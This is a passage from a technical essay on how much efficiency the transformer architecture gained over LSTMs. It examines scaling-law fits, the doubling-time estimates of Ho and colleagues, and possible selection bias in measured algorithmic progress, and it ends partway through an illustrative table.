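| Gain at 10^25 operations | 7.2× (3.3–45.7×) | 9.6× (4.3–34.5×) |
| Gain at 10^22 operations | 6.6× (3.2–28.2×) | 8.4× (4.2–19.5×) |
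| Share of algorithmic progress | 20% | 23% |

The intervals look narrower partly because they cover 90% instead of 95%. In their summary of findings, Ho and colleagues still give 3× to 46×, the range from the earlier version. When they added the transformer term to their other equations, most gave gains of a similar size, but three gave notably larger ones. The choice of equation therefore adds uncertainty that the intervals in the table don't include.

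Some later work credits Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60×. This figure seems to be Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 61×, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example when they introduce their own method.

### How far the estimates really disagree

Without the ensembles and the 2014 baseline, the estimates mostly agree. The translation results give a gain of 6× to 9× against GNMT, and the language modelling results give 7× to 10×. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the two sets of numbers measure different things.

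Translation systems work on single sentences, so a recurrent network has to retain information over fewer words. Language models read longer texts, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers on later tokens. The gain should therefore probably be larger in language modelling, especially with long contexts. Ho and colleagues say that evaluations with more than 1,000 tokens of context might show a bigger advantage for transformers, but they didn't control for context length. They roughly calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. If transformers in the dataset typically had longer contexts, the transformer term includes some of that effect.

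Tokenization could have a similar influence, because language models moved from whole words to word pieces around the time that transformers took over. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which this change alone cut the perplexity of an LSTM by about 30%. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.36, more than twice the transformer's 0.14. They expect the switch to exaggerate progress from about the time of OpenAI's first GPT model onward. Their doubling time barely changed when they allowed for vocabulary size, which suggests that the overall trend is sound but doesn't directly test the transformer term.

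In another case they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop of 0.39 in the loss with no change in architecture. Ho and colleagues expect differences in data to affect only a small number of their models, but even a few could matter for an effect as small as 4.6%.

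Differences in compute budget also contribute to the gap between estimates. About 80% of the models whose compute Ho and colleagues know used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations. The 7.2× gain at 10^25 is therefore an extrapolation to a budget a thousand times larger than the top of that range, and it assumes that the percentage advantage stays the same. If the advantage grows with compute, the fit gives something like an average over the smaller budgets, and the true gain at 10^25 is larger than 7.2×.

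It is less clear how much the gain depends on the level of performance at which it is measured. In translation, the gain was 61× at a BLEU score of 34.8 and 9× at 39.9, but these figures have different baselines, so the difference is weak evidence that the level matters. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown measured progress at two levels of accuracy and found similar doubling times of 16 and 17 months. But they argue that progress toward a given level is probably fastest before any system reaches it, and a comparison with an existing system misses that progress. For the transformer, the missed progress would be the gain at scores that no recurrent network of the time could reach.

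### Well-tuned LSTMs and borrowed techniques

A more serious objection is that the older networks could have done better. Developers may have tuned them badly or trained them without techniques that became common around the same time as the transformer. Some of the gain attributed to the transformer would then come from better tuning and those techniques.

Tuning can change an estimate by this much. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the schedule of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) often raised the measured efficiency of image networks by 2–4×, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy. In language modelling, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom's *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) used large-scale automatic tuning to compare several recurrent designs. Standard LSTMs, once properly tuned and regularised, beat newer designs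 that other researchers had reported as better. The tests used Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, two of the three benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' dataset. An LSTM result published as a baseline for a new architecture may therefore fall well short of what an LSTM can do.

The original transformer paper reports how much the model gained from two techniques that an LSTM can also use: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. The base transformer scored 25.8 on the paper's English–German development set, 24.6 without dropout, and 25.3 without label smoothing. Replacing the eight parallel attention operations in each layer with a single one lowered the score to 24.9, so dropout contributed slightly more than this central feature of the architecture. ConvS2S gained 1.2 points, as much as the transformer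 gained from dropout, by using eight networks instead of one.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) tested the objection directly in translation. It describes RNMT+, a recurrent system with many of the newer techniques, including label smoothing, layer normalization (which keeps the size of the signals in a network stable) and the transformer's multi-head attention. On English to French, RNMT+ and the big transformer both beat GNMT by about 2 BLEU points, and RNMT+ had a slightly higher average score than the transformer. RNMT+ also needed fewer operations per example, although the two models had a similar number of parameters.

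If RNMT+, the recurrent network, and the transformer saw the training data a similar number of times, RNMT+ needed no more training compute for the same quality. The 6–9× gain over GNMT would then come almost entirely from techniques that also work in a recurrent network. The transformer's remaining advantage was mainly speed. The base transformer was the fastest of the systems to train, and the transformers used 16 GPUs, compared with 32 for RNMT+.

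One argument for a larger gain is that RNMT+, unlike the LSTMs people used before 2017, took multi-head attention from the transformer, so some of its improvement over GNMT came from the transformer. How much credit the transformer should get depends on the rule for dividing credit between inventions that work together. But multi-head attention can be used with recurrence, and giving up recurrence is what made the transformer a new architecture.

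Tuning also uses compute. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, as most studies do, and they note that some inventions make a network easier to train by widening the range of settings that work. An LSTM that does well only after a large automatic search needs many more operations in total than its final run uses. If transformers are less sensitive to their settings, counting only the final run understates their advantage. The comparison also favors LSTMs in one way, because researchers had spent years tuning them, while the transformer of 2017 was a first attempt.

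The 6–9× figure is probably a fair estimate of what a translation team would have saved by switching from GNMT to the transformer in 2017. It is too high as an estimate of what attention saves over recurrence when both use the same training techniques, and for single sentences that saving may have been close to nothing. Language models work with much longer texts, where recurrent networks are weakest, so the near-tie in translation may not apply to them.

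## Training experiments that compare LSTMs and transformers across budgets

Few teams have trained both architectures on the same text at several budgets. Gundlach and colleagues did so with small models and found that the transformer's reducible loss fell faster than the LSTM's as compute grew. When they extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the budget of a notable model in 2023, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 352×. Their largest runs used about 1/65,000 of that compute, so the 352× figure is mostly extrapolation.

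The numbers below come from the latest version of the paper. Earlier versions gave different totals. Gundlach and colleagues previously estimated all algorithmic progress up to 2023 at 6,930×, but their latest estimate is 3,360×.

### What they trained

The LSTM in these experiments has a single wide layer. Most of its settings come from Melis and colleagues, whose automatic tuning produced some of the strongest LSTMs of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with two transformers. The modern one has the components developers now use by default. The early one is identical except that it uses older versions of the activation function, normalization, position signal and learning-rate schedule.

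All the models were trained on 128-token sequences from C4, a public collection of web text. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million.

Each model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice what the Chinchilla rule recommends. The researchers only needed the frontier, their term for the lowest loss that any model of a given design had reached at each amount of compute. Long runs suited this purpose because they continue past a model's best point, which a run that stops too early would never reach.

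A learning rate that suits a transformer may be poor for an LSTM, so the researchers tuned the rate separately for each design. At each of 11 widths, they tried eight rates in short runs that used 5% of the recommended number of tokens. They estimated the best rate at each width, then fitted a curve to set the rate for every model size. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, so the study was very small by the field's standards.

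### The fitted curves

For each design, Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the power law L − E = K · C^(−a) to the frontier from 10^16 operations upward:

| Design | Scaling exponent a | Constant K | R² (1 is a perfect fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

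The exponents of the LSTM and the modern transformer differ by 0.026, and 0.022 of that difference had already appeared with the early transformer, so later improvements to the transformer changed the exponent very little. The choice of optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the network) also had little effect on it. A transformer trained with an older optimizer, SGD, needed 1.67× as much compute as one trained with the newer AdamW, but its exponent was nearly the same. This is a useful control because it means the method doesn't produce a lower exponent every time one design is worse than another.

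The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3), and 29× as much to reach 2.5. In the small-scale test, the early transformer needed 1.33× as much compute as the modern one, so its advantage over the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 was about 6×, close to the 6–9× from the translation comparisons with GNMT. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77× for the compute budgets of 2017. The 352× figure at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP assumes that developers divided compute between parameters and data as they did before Chinchilla.

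Even the 29× figure involves some extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM used about 1.0 × 10^17 operations, and the fitted curve gives a reducible loss of 2.9 at that budget. Reaching 2.5 would have taken about eight times more operations. Within the range that training runs of both designs cover, the largest gap is about 14×.

### Two answers from the same curves

To find the gain at some budget, set the two reducible losses equal:

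K_L · C_L^(−a_L) = K_T · C_T^(−a_T)

The transformer's gain is C_L/C_T, where C_L and C_T are the compute the LSTM and the transformer need to reach the same loss. Setting the losses equal gives one equation with two unknowns, so the gain at a quoted budget depends on whether that budget is C_L or C_T.

Take the early transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Its reducible loss is

74.9 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.089) = 0.806

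and an LSTM with the same budget has

39.7 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.067) = 1.310

The LSTM's loss is higher by a factor of 1.625. If the transformer keeps its budget, the LSTM has to get from 1.310 down to 0.806 along its own curve, and compute along that curve grows as the loss to the power −1/0.067. The gain is

1.625^(1/0.067) ≈ 1,400

If the LSTM keeps its budget instead, the transformer only has to reach 1.310, and the saving comes from moving along the transformer's curve:

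1.625^(1/0.089) ≈ 234

The sixfold difference arises because both losses fall slowly as compute grows. Halving the reducible loss takes about 2,400 times more compute with the early transformer and about 31,000 times more with the LSTM. A modest ratio between the losses therefore corresponds to a much larger ratio in compute, and the size of that ratio depends heavily on which curve is used to convert between them. If the two curves had the same exponent, both methods would give the same answer.

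The disagreement grows with the budget:

| Budget (operations) | Gain if this is the transformer's budget | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14× | 7× |
| 10^18 | 62× | 22× |
| 10^20 | 283× | 70× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400× | 234× |

Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain with the older method's budget held fixed, which corresponds to the right-hand column, but their 352× seems to belong with the left-hand column. By their formula, the older division between parameters and data lowered a transformer's efficiency by a factor of about 3.7 at this budget. Dividing the left-hand column's 1,400 by 3.7 gives about 380, which is close to 352, while dividing the right-hand column's 234 by 3.7 gives only 63.

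The rest of the difference between 380× and 352× is well within rounding error. An exponent printed as 0.067 could be anything from 0.0665 to 0.0675, and that alone could put the 1,400× figure anywhere from about 2,170× to 910×.

The left-hand column is the more natural choice for describing what happened historically, since developers trained transformers at these budgets and hardly anyone trained LSTMs. But it needs far more extrapolation. An LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 operations to match the transformer, about 180 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments. The lower figure, 234×, has better support, though it still requires extending the LSTM's curve by a factor of 130,000 and the transformer's by a factor of 280.

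### How fast the gap widens

With the transformer's budget held fixed, the gain grows as C^(a_T/a_L − 1). The exponent in this expression is 0.33 for the early transformer and 0.39 for the modern one. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the yearly growth in the gain is

4.1^0.33 ≈ 1.59 for the early transformer

4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.73 for the modern transformer

The gap with the LSTM therefore widens by roughly 60–70% a year, a range that includes the 63% Gundlach and colleagues report. If the LSTM's budget grows 4.1-fold a year instead, the gap widens more slowly, by 42% a year for the early transformer and 48% for the modern one.

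These rates depend only on the exponents. If the LSTM was 10% worse than it should have been at every budget, the estimated gain would be too large but its growth rate would be right. If this shortfall increased steadily as the LSTM grew, both would be wrong.

### How sensitive the result is to the exponents

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain of 3,360× changes when the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger. If the altered curve must still pass through the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If they change the exponent but keep K fixed, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×.

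The second range probably means little. K is the reducible loss the formula gives for a budget of one operation, so holding K fixed makes the curve pivot at a point 16 orders of magnitude below the data. The published ranges match a change in the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.0735 or 0.0605. With K fixed, that change would move the LSTM's reducible loss at 10^16 operations from the fitted 3.4 to about 2.6 or 4.3, and the measurements already rule out both values.

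The most credible range is 485× to 35,860×, but its upper end is still 74 times its lower end. If everything except the architecture gap stays the same, the 352× figure could be anywhere from about 50× to 3,800×. The gap for the modern transformer would widen by between 45% and 113% a year.

The statistical uncertainty of each fitted exponent is ±0.001 or less, much smaller than the 0.0065 shift in this test. But that uncertainty only measures how closely the points follow the line. Gundlach and colleagues say the choice of training settings, dataset and irreducible loss probably matters more. The irreducible loss, E, seems to be the least worrying of these. When they fitted E separately for each design, it came out close to 1.9 for all of them, and values between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total much less than changes in the exponent did.

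### Was the LSTM good enough?

The main worry is that the researchers could have trained the LSTM better. The recipe from Melis and colleagues uses dropout, which helps when a network sees a small dataset many times but hurts performance when there is plenty of fresh web text. They report that switching it off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. In reducible loss this is a fall from 4.6 to 4.0, which would otherwise take about eight times more compute. If they had kept dropout on, as was standard in 2017, the gap between the LSTM and the transformer at small budgets would have looked several times larger.

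An improvement of the same percentage at every budget wouldn't affect the exponent. One that grows with size would, and it wouldn't have to be large, because the LSTM's curve rests on only about one order of magnitude in compute. Suppose the LSTM was as good as possible at 10^16 operations, but its reducible loss was 5% too high at 10^17. Its true exponent would be

0.067 + log(1.05)/log(10) = 0.088

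which is almost the same as the early transformer's 0.089. An error of about 0.14 in the total loss at one end of the curve could thus produce the entire difference in exponents. The separate search for learning rates makes such an error less likely. It doesn't cover the other settings, which stayed at values chosen for LSTMs of about 10 million parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers well. Porian and colleagues provide support for the transformer exponent, having found values of 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer and slightly different data, but there is no comparable check for the LSTM exponent on web text.

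Another possible weakness is how the LSTM's parameters are divided. The largest LSTM is 384 wide and the tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, so the table that holds one vector per token takes 50,257 × 384 = 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters. That leaves about 1.2 million for the LSTM layer itself. The largest transformer is 256 wide, so its table takes 12.9 million parameters and about 16 million remain for the layers that process the text. As the LSTM grew, most of the added parameters went into the table rather than the LSTM layer.

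Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent, so one layer is probably right at the sizes they tested. But nobody would build an LSTM trained with 10^22 operations as one enormous layer, and the exponent of a one-layer network may be a poor guide to that of a deep one.

Transformers gain most from tokens far back in the text, so sequences of 128 tokens limit their advantage. But the LSTM was also limited, because the researchers cut its backward pass into stretches of 32 tokens, a common way to save memory. Although the LSTM could carry information further than that, it got no direct training signal for doing so, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens.

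The translation results provide a rough outside check on the fitted curves. The curves would predict a gain of about 76× for the early transformer if the LSTM's budget were GNMT's 1.4 × 10^20 operations, but the actual comparison gave 9×. Translation is a different task with shorter texts, so exact agreement would be surprising. GNMT was also a much better recurrent network than a single LSTM layer, with eight layers in both its encoder and decoder. The curves seem to describe plain LSTMs on web text, and they may badly overstate the gain over the best recurrent systems of the time.

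Forethought calls the paper good evidence that scale-dependent algorithms are very important. It does seem to be good evidence that the gain grew with compute in these experiments, but the evidence for any particular gain at 10^22 operations is much weaker.

### Earlier evidence on exponents

LSTMs fell behind transformers on later tokens in the 1,024-token texts that Kaplan and colleagues used, which suggests one reason the two architectures' scaling exponents might differ. Small models mostly learn patterns among neighbouring words, which an LSTM handles well. As models improve, more of the remaining loss may come from connections across longer distances, where the LSTM is weak. This can't be the full explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues found a large difference with only 128 tokens.

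The closest match is a speech study, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next stretch of an audio recording, using 23,000 hours of voice commands. They found the best ratio of width to depth for each architecture and kept it fixed as the models grew. The reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving it took about 64 times as much compute with the LSTM and 34 times as much with the transformer.

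The transformer's gain over the LSTM also grows with compute in speech, but more slowly than in text. It grows as C^0.18, with an exponent about half that found for text, so it would increase by 29% a year if compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Droppo and Elibol found that the LSTM was better at small sizes, but they expected the transformer to become more efficient at larger sizes if the trends continued. In the text experiments, the transformer was already well ahead in the smallest runs, and the two curves would meet only if extended down to around 10^13 operations.

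The studies differ partly in the quality of their LSTMs. The speech LSTMs gained a layer for every 256 units of width and had layer normalization and residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip a layer, making deep networks easier to train). A better-designed LSTM may therefore have a better exponent, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

Other researchers have found that architecture barely affects exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017), who saw no difference between the LSTM and another recurrent design, the recurrent highway network. Both designs are recurrent, so this comparison provides little evidence about the transformer. Bansal and colleagues (2022) provide more relevant evidence from machine translation, where they found similar exponents for several kinds of transformer and for a hybrid of transformer and LSTM. But they didn't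 test a purely recurrent system.

Both studies also measured how the loss falls with more data, but the exponent for compute depends on both this and how the loss falls with model size. With Chinchilla's published values, the exponent for compute is 0.154. If an LSTM had the same data exponent β but a size exponent α of 0.18 instead of 0.34, its compute exponent would be 0.110, a drop of nearly 30%. This is about as large as the drop between the modern transformer and the LSTM. An LSTM could therefore learn from extra data as well as a transformer does and still benefit much less from extra compute, because it gains less from being larger.

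According to several theories of scaling laws, however, the exponent comes from properties of the training data, so a better architecture should shift the curve without changing the exponent. These theories don't fit the text and speech results well, unless the LSTMs in both fell further short of their best possible performance as they grew.

### Recurrence, or the LSTM of 2017?

The LSTM and the transformer differ in much more than the choice between recurrence and attention. A transformer alternates attention with feedforward layers, which process each position separately, and has residual connections throughout. A one-layer LSTM has no such feedforward layers or residual connections. Gundlach and colleagues changed all of this at once, so we can't tell from their exponents which change mattered.

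Beck and colleagues provide a cleaner test. Their xLSTM layers alternate with feedforward layers, as attention layers do in the transformer, and they trained both models with the same recipe and data. The main remaining difference is how information moves between positions. The training runs ranged from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 operations, which includes the 1.3 × 10^22 that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget in this range.

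The transformer and the xLSTM have almost the same exponents. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the transformer's is 0.050 and the xLSTM's is 0.047. At higher ratios, up to 550, they differ by only 0.001 or 0.002. At 110 tokens per parameter, for example, the transformer's is 0.047 and the xLSTM's is 0.046.

These values are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues because Beck and colleagues fitted the total loss, including the part that no training can remove. If we treat the earlier curves the same way, the total loss between 10^16 and 10^17 operations falls with an exponent of about 0.053 for the modern transformer and 0.042 for the classic LSTM. The transformer's exponent is about 27% higher than the classic LSTM's, but only 2–6% higher than the xLSTM's.

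The small remaining difference favours the transformer, and it could matter over a large enough range of compute. Suppose the transformer's loss is 2% higher than the xLSTM's at some budget. With exponents of 0.050 and 0.047, the transformer would catch up after compute grew about 740-fold. With 0.047 and 0.046, it would take a 400-million-fold increase. Since the exponents are only given to three decimal places, the results don't show whether the transformer would catch up at a realistic budget.

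The default text length of 8,192 tokens favours the xLSTM, but Beck and colleagues repeated part of the comparison at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. The xLSTM was still better at 2,048, though by less. They also found that the best xLSTM and the best transformer of the same size had about the same loss. The xLSTM's advantage seems to come mainly from using less compute per step, which lets developers train a larger network on the same compute budget, and much less from learning more per parameter. At 128 tokens, where attention adds almost no compute, this advantage would probably be very small.

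Other research on architectures whose compute grows linearly with text length has found similar results. Beck and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that several such designs scaled about as well as transformers, and Poli and colleagues (2024), who found that combining them with attention could beat a pure transformer. Like Beck and colleagues, these studies compare losses. A network with a fixed-size memory may have a similar loss to a transformer and still be worse at tasks that require looking up details from a long text.

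So the poor exponent is probably specific to the LSTM of 2017 rather than common to all networks that carry a memory forward. But it is debatable how far the xLSTM counts as recurrent. In the classic LSTM, the gates at each step depend on the hidden state from the previous step, and the xLSTM drops this dependence so that it can train in parallel. If that dependence is what hurt the exponent, the critics of recurrence were partly right.

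### If research on recurrent networks had continued

The 352× figure compares transformers with LSTMs as they were in 2017. Without the transformer, researchers would have kept working on recurrent networks, and the transformer's advantage over the resulting networks might have been far smaller.

Several parts of a better recurrent model already existed. Recurrent translation systems had used attention for years before 2017, and GNMT showed that developers could train deep stacks of LSTM layers. RNMT+ matched the transformer's translation quality in 2018, although it borrowed multi-head attention. If researchers had found something like the xLSTM by, say, 2020, the transformer would have brought a large gain for three years and little after that. The transformer's advantage could keep growing by 60% a year only if nobody improved the LSTM.

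A good argument against this version of history is that the xLSTM, which appeared in 2024, drew on seven years of experience with transformers. Its pattern of alternating layers, its training recipe and the knowledge of how to spend a large budget all came from that work. LSTMs also made less use of parallel chips, so trying ideas at scale would have been slower and more expensive, and developers might have had less reason to build large models at all. Research on recurrent models might then have taken much longer to reach the same point.

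Researchers could test part of this question by starting from the one-layer LSTM, adding residual connections, feedforward layers and greater depth one at a time, and measuring the exponent after each change. All of these were available by 2017. If they brought the exponent close to 0.089, most of the growing gap would come from how people built LSTMs at the time, and the transformer's own contribution would look much more like a fixed gain. If the exponent stayed near 0.067 until the step-by-step dependence between hidden states was removed, the transformer would deserve credit for the growing gap because it removed that dependence.

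## Whether measured progress became faster after 2017

A training experiment can compare two architectures, but judging whether progress became faster requires evidence from the whole field. The main evidence comes from the 231 published language models that Ho and colleagues collected and also used to estimate the 8-month doubling time.

### From publication dates to a doubling time

Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency grows by a steady percentage each year, so a later model gets more out of the same parameters and data. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, published at date Y, they define effective parameters and effective data as

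N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y0))

where Y0 is a reference date. Putting these into the Chinchilla formula, without its irreducible term, gives

L = (A/N^α) · exp(−α_year(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^β) · exp(−β_year(Y − Y0))

Here α_year and β_year set how fast each term falls with time alone. Dividing them by α and β converts time into resources, so α′ = α_year/α and β′ = β_year/β. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. With the fitted values from the earlier version of the paper, this is

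0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year

The doubling time is then ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median from 100 random resamples of the data.

Nearly all of this progress is in the use of data, but the fit can't really separate data from parameters. In the resamples, one yearly effect tends to rise when the other falls, and only the combined rate is statistically significant. The rate is also sensitive to β, because it divides one small number by another. In the NeurIPS version β_year hardly changed, but β fell from 0.040 to 0.030, which accounts for most of the drop in the first row of this table:

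| Doubling time in months (95% intervals) | Earlier version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) |

Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their data and changed how they combine equations to better reflect the disagreement between them. The NeurIPS abstract gives a headline estimate of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Efficiency would grow 64-fold a year at 2 months and 1.5-fold at 22. Later work doesn't always use the wider interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, still uses 8.4 months with the range of 4.5 to 14.3.

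### Separate rates before and after a cutoff

To test for a change in growth rate, Ho and colleagues added a variable that is 0 for models published before the start of a cutoff year and 1 for later models, which allowed the two groups to have different doubling times. They tried each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff.

Progress was faster after the cutoff in all five cases. The difference was very pronounced with the 2017 cutoff and usually marginal with the others. Ho and colleagues conclude that this isn't strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though the test has little statistical power and could have missed a smaller one.

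With five cutoffs, one striking result is not very surprising. If each cutoff had a 5% chance of looking striking by luck and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one striking result would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The true figure is lower because the five tests reuse the same models. One could also argue that 2017 wasn't an arbitrary year, since anyone interested in the transformer would have picked it in advance.

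But the timing doesn't fit the transformer well. The cutoff is the start of 2017, about half a year before the transformer paper, and the earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset (the type behind the GPT models) is from 2018. Moving the cutoff to 2018 only shifts the 2017 models into the earlier group, and most of these were presumably recurrent. If transformers had made progress faster, the change should be at least as clear with the 2018 cutoff. The contrast at 2017 may reflect sparse early data or better LSTMs, such as the well-tuned ones Melis and colleagues published that year.

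Even a real contrast at 2017 wouldn't establish faster growth, because a jump can produce it too. Suppose efficiency doubles every 12 months throughout, with a single tenfold jump at the start of 2018. An analyst fits a line to models spread evenly over 2017–2022, starting from the level that the old trend had reached by 2017. The jump is worth 3.32 doublings, and the best-fitting slope is

1 + 3.32 × 17.5/72 = 1.81 doublings a year

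The fraction comes from applying the least-squares formula to a jump one year into a six-year period. The analyst would report that the doubling time fell from 12 months to 6.6 months, although the underlying rate never changed. A separate term for the jump would help, but only if it had the right date and allowed for slow adoption.

The same calculation with a 2018 cutoff gives a doubling time of 6.0 months after the cutoff, an even larger contrast. So the marginal result at 2018 is evidence against both a big visible jump and much faster growth, but only weak evidence, because the test is weak.

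### Leaving out the transformers

Fitting the equation to only the 127 non-transformer models would remove the step from LSTM to transformer. If the efficiency of these models had doubled every 16 months, for example, compared with every 8 months for the whole dataset, the transformer and its successors would account for much of the measured speed. If the two rates were similar, the case for a change in growth rate would be weaker.

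Ho and colleagues tried this in the earlier version and got a doubling time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the whole dataset. But the 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative doubling time means that efficiency was falling. Very slow change in either direction corresponds to a very long doubling time, so the interval, read literally, includes efficiency halving every year but excludes efficiency staying constant.

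The NeurIPS version gives only a 90% interval, from −11.7 to 8.0 months, which doesn't contain the earlier central estimate of 8.8 months. That estimate is therefore no evidence that recurrent networks were improving as fast as the field. Even a precise result would have been hard to interpret, because some of the non-transformer models date from after 2017 and could include ideas from transformer research.

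### Letting the exponents change

Ho and colleagues also fitted equations in which the scaling exponents aren't fixed. To compare them, they removed one model at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the loss of the missing model. The table gives the lowest mean squared error for each equation:

| Equation | Earlier version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, fixed exponents (preferred) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
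| Steady progress, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Steady progress, exponents that drift over time | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| No progress over time, fixed exponents | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

An equation with separate exponents for transformers is the closest test of a scale-dependent gain. If the transformer changed how loss responds to compute, this equation should predict better than the preferred one. It did slightly worse in the earlier data and does slightly better in the corrected data, where its error is about 6% lower. Ho and colleagues still say that their preferred equation outperforms the alternatives, although it no longer outperforms this one. But they treat errors of 0.048 and 0.042 as essentially equal when they choose between two other equations, and by that standard the data don't favour either equation here.

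The equation in which only the exponents change over time, which attributes all progress to better scaling, did about as badly on the earlier data as assuming no progress at all. On the corrected data, it did better than that only without a penalty on large coefficients. The fitted changes in the exponents were also tiny, with coefficients of about 0.001 to 0.01. Ho and colleagues conclude from these results that progress through exponents was negligible.

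This conclusion may be too strong. The drift is proportional to the logarithm of the year. If that means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so a coefficient of 0.01 leaves the exponents almost fixed, and the equation was unlikely to detect a change. If it means years since some starting point, the same coefficient could move an exponent by about 0.02 over 11 years, which is large compared with the fitted values of 0.03 to 0.08. Either way, a smooth drift poorly describes a new architecture that arrives with a different exponent.

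### Did progress slow down afterward?

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. They find increased spending on compute a more convincing explanation for this drop than the transformer being a pivotal invention and later ones mattering less, because their cutoff tests show no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018 and, if anything, a slight speed-up.

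The lack of a measured slowdown is a reasonable argument against a pure level jump. In the example with a constant 12-month doubling time and a tenfold jump in 2018, a 2020 cutoff puts the jump in the earlier group. The fitted doubling time would then rise sharply, from 6.9 months for 2014–2019 to 12 months afterward. Ho and colleagues found no such slowdown, but if their test was too weak to detect a speed-up, it could easily have missed a slowdown too.

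Growing compute budgets could also have hidden a slowdown, because a scale-dependent gain looks like continuing progress while budgets rise. Suppose new inventions brought one doubling a year before the transformer and only 0.4 afterward. With k = 0.33, the value for Gundlach and colleagues' early transformer, and budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, growth in compute adds 0.33 × log₂(4.1) = 0.67 doublings a year. The total is 1.07, so measured progress would continue at about its old pace even though invention had slowed by more than half. For the most compute-intensive models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth at about fivefold a year, which would add 0.77 doublings a year.

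The objection applies most directly to a series of frontier models. Ho and colleagues' dataset also includes many small models from recent years, and their equation adjusts for parameters and data, so the fitted exponents should absorb some of the effect that would otherwise appear in the yearly trend. It is hard to say how much, because the equation uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers.

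A simpler check holds performance fixed, which removes the effect of rising budgets. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the loss of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and compared their training compute. Efficiency doubled every 11.7 months, or every 16.6 months when the reference was ALiBi, a later transformer. Almost all of these models are transformers, so the figures don't reflect the gain from replacing the LSTM. Both doubling times are longer than the 6 to 8 months for the whole period, as one would expect if that average includes a jump. But each rests on fewer than ten models, and the earlier version, which used other reference models, gave doubling times as short as 5.9 months.

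### When developers choose their budgets

Ho and colleagues' equation assigns the same algorithmic efficiency to every model from the same date. But some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and each knows roughly how good its algorithms are before deciding how much to spend. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can distort the measured rate of progress.

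Take two laboratories in two successive years, and suppose that only data and algorithms matter. The numbers are doublings above a common starting point:

| Model | Algorithms | Data | Effective data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, better laboratory | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Year 1, weaker laboratory | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Year 2, better laboratory | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Year 2, weaker laboratory | 1 | 16 | 17 |

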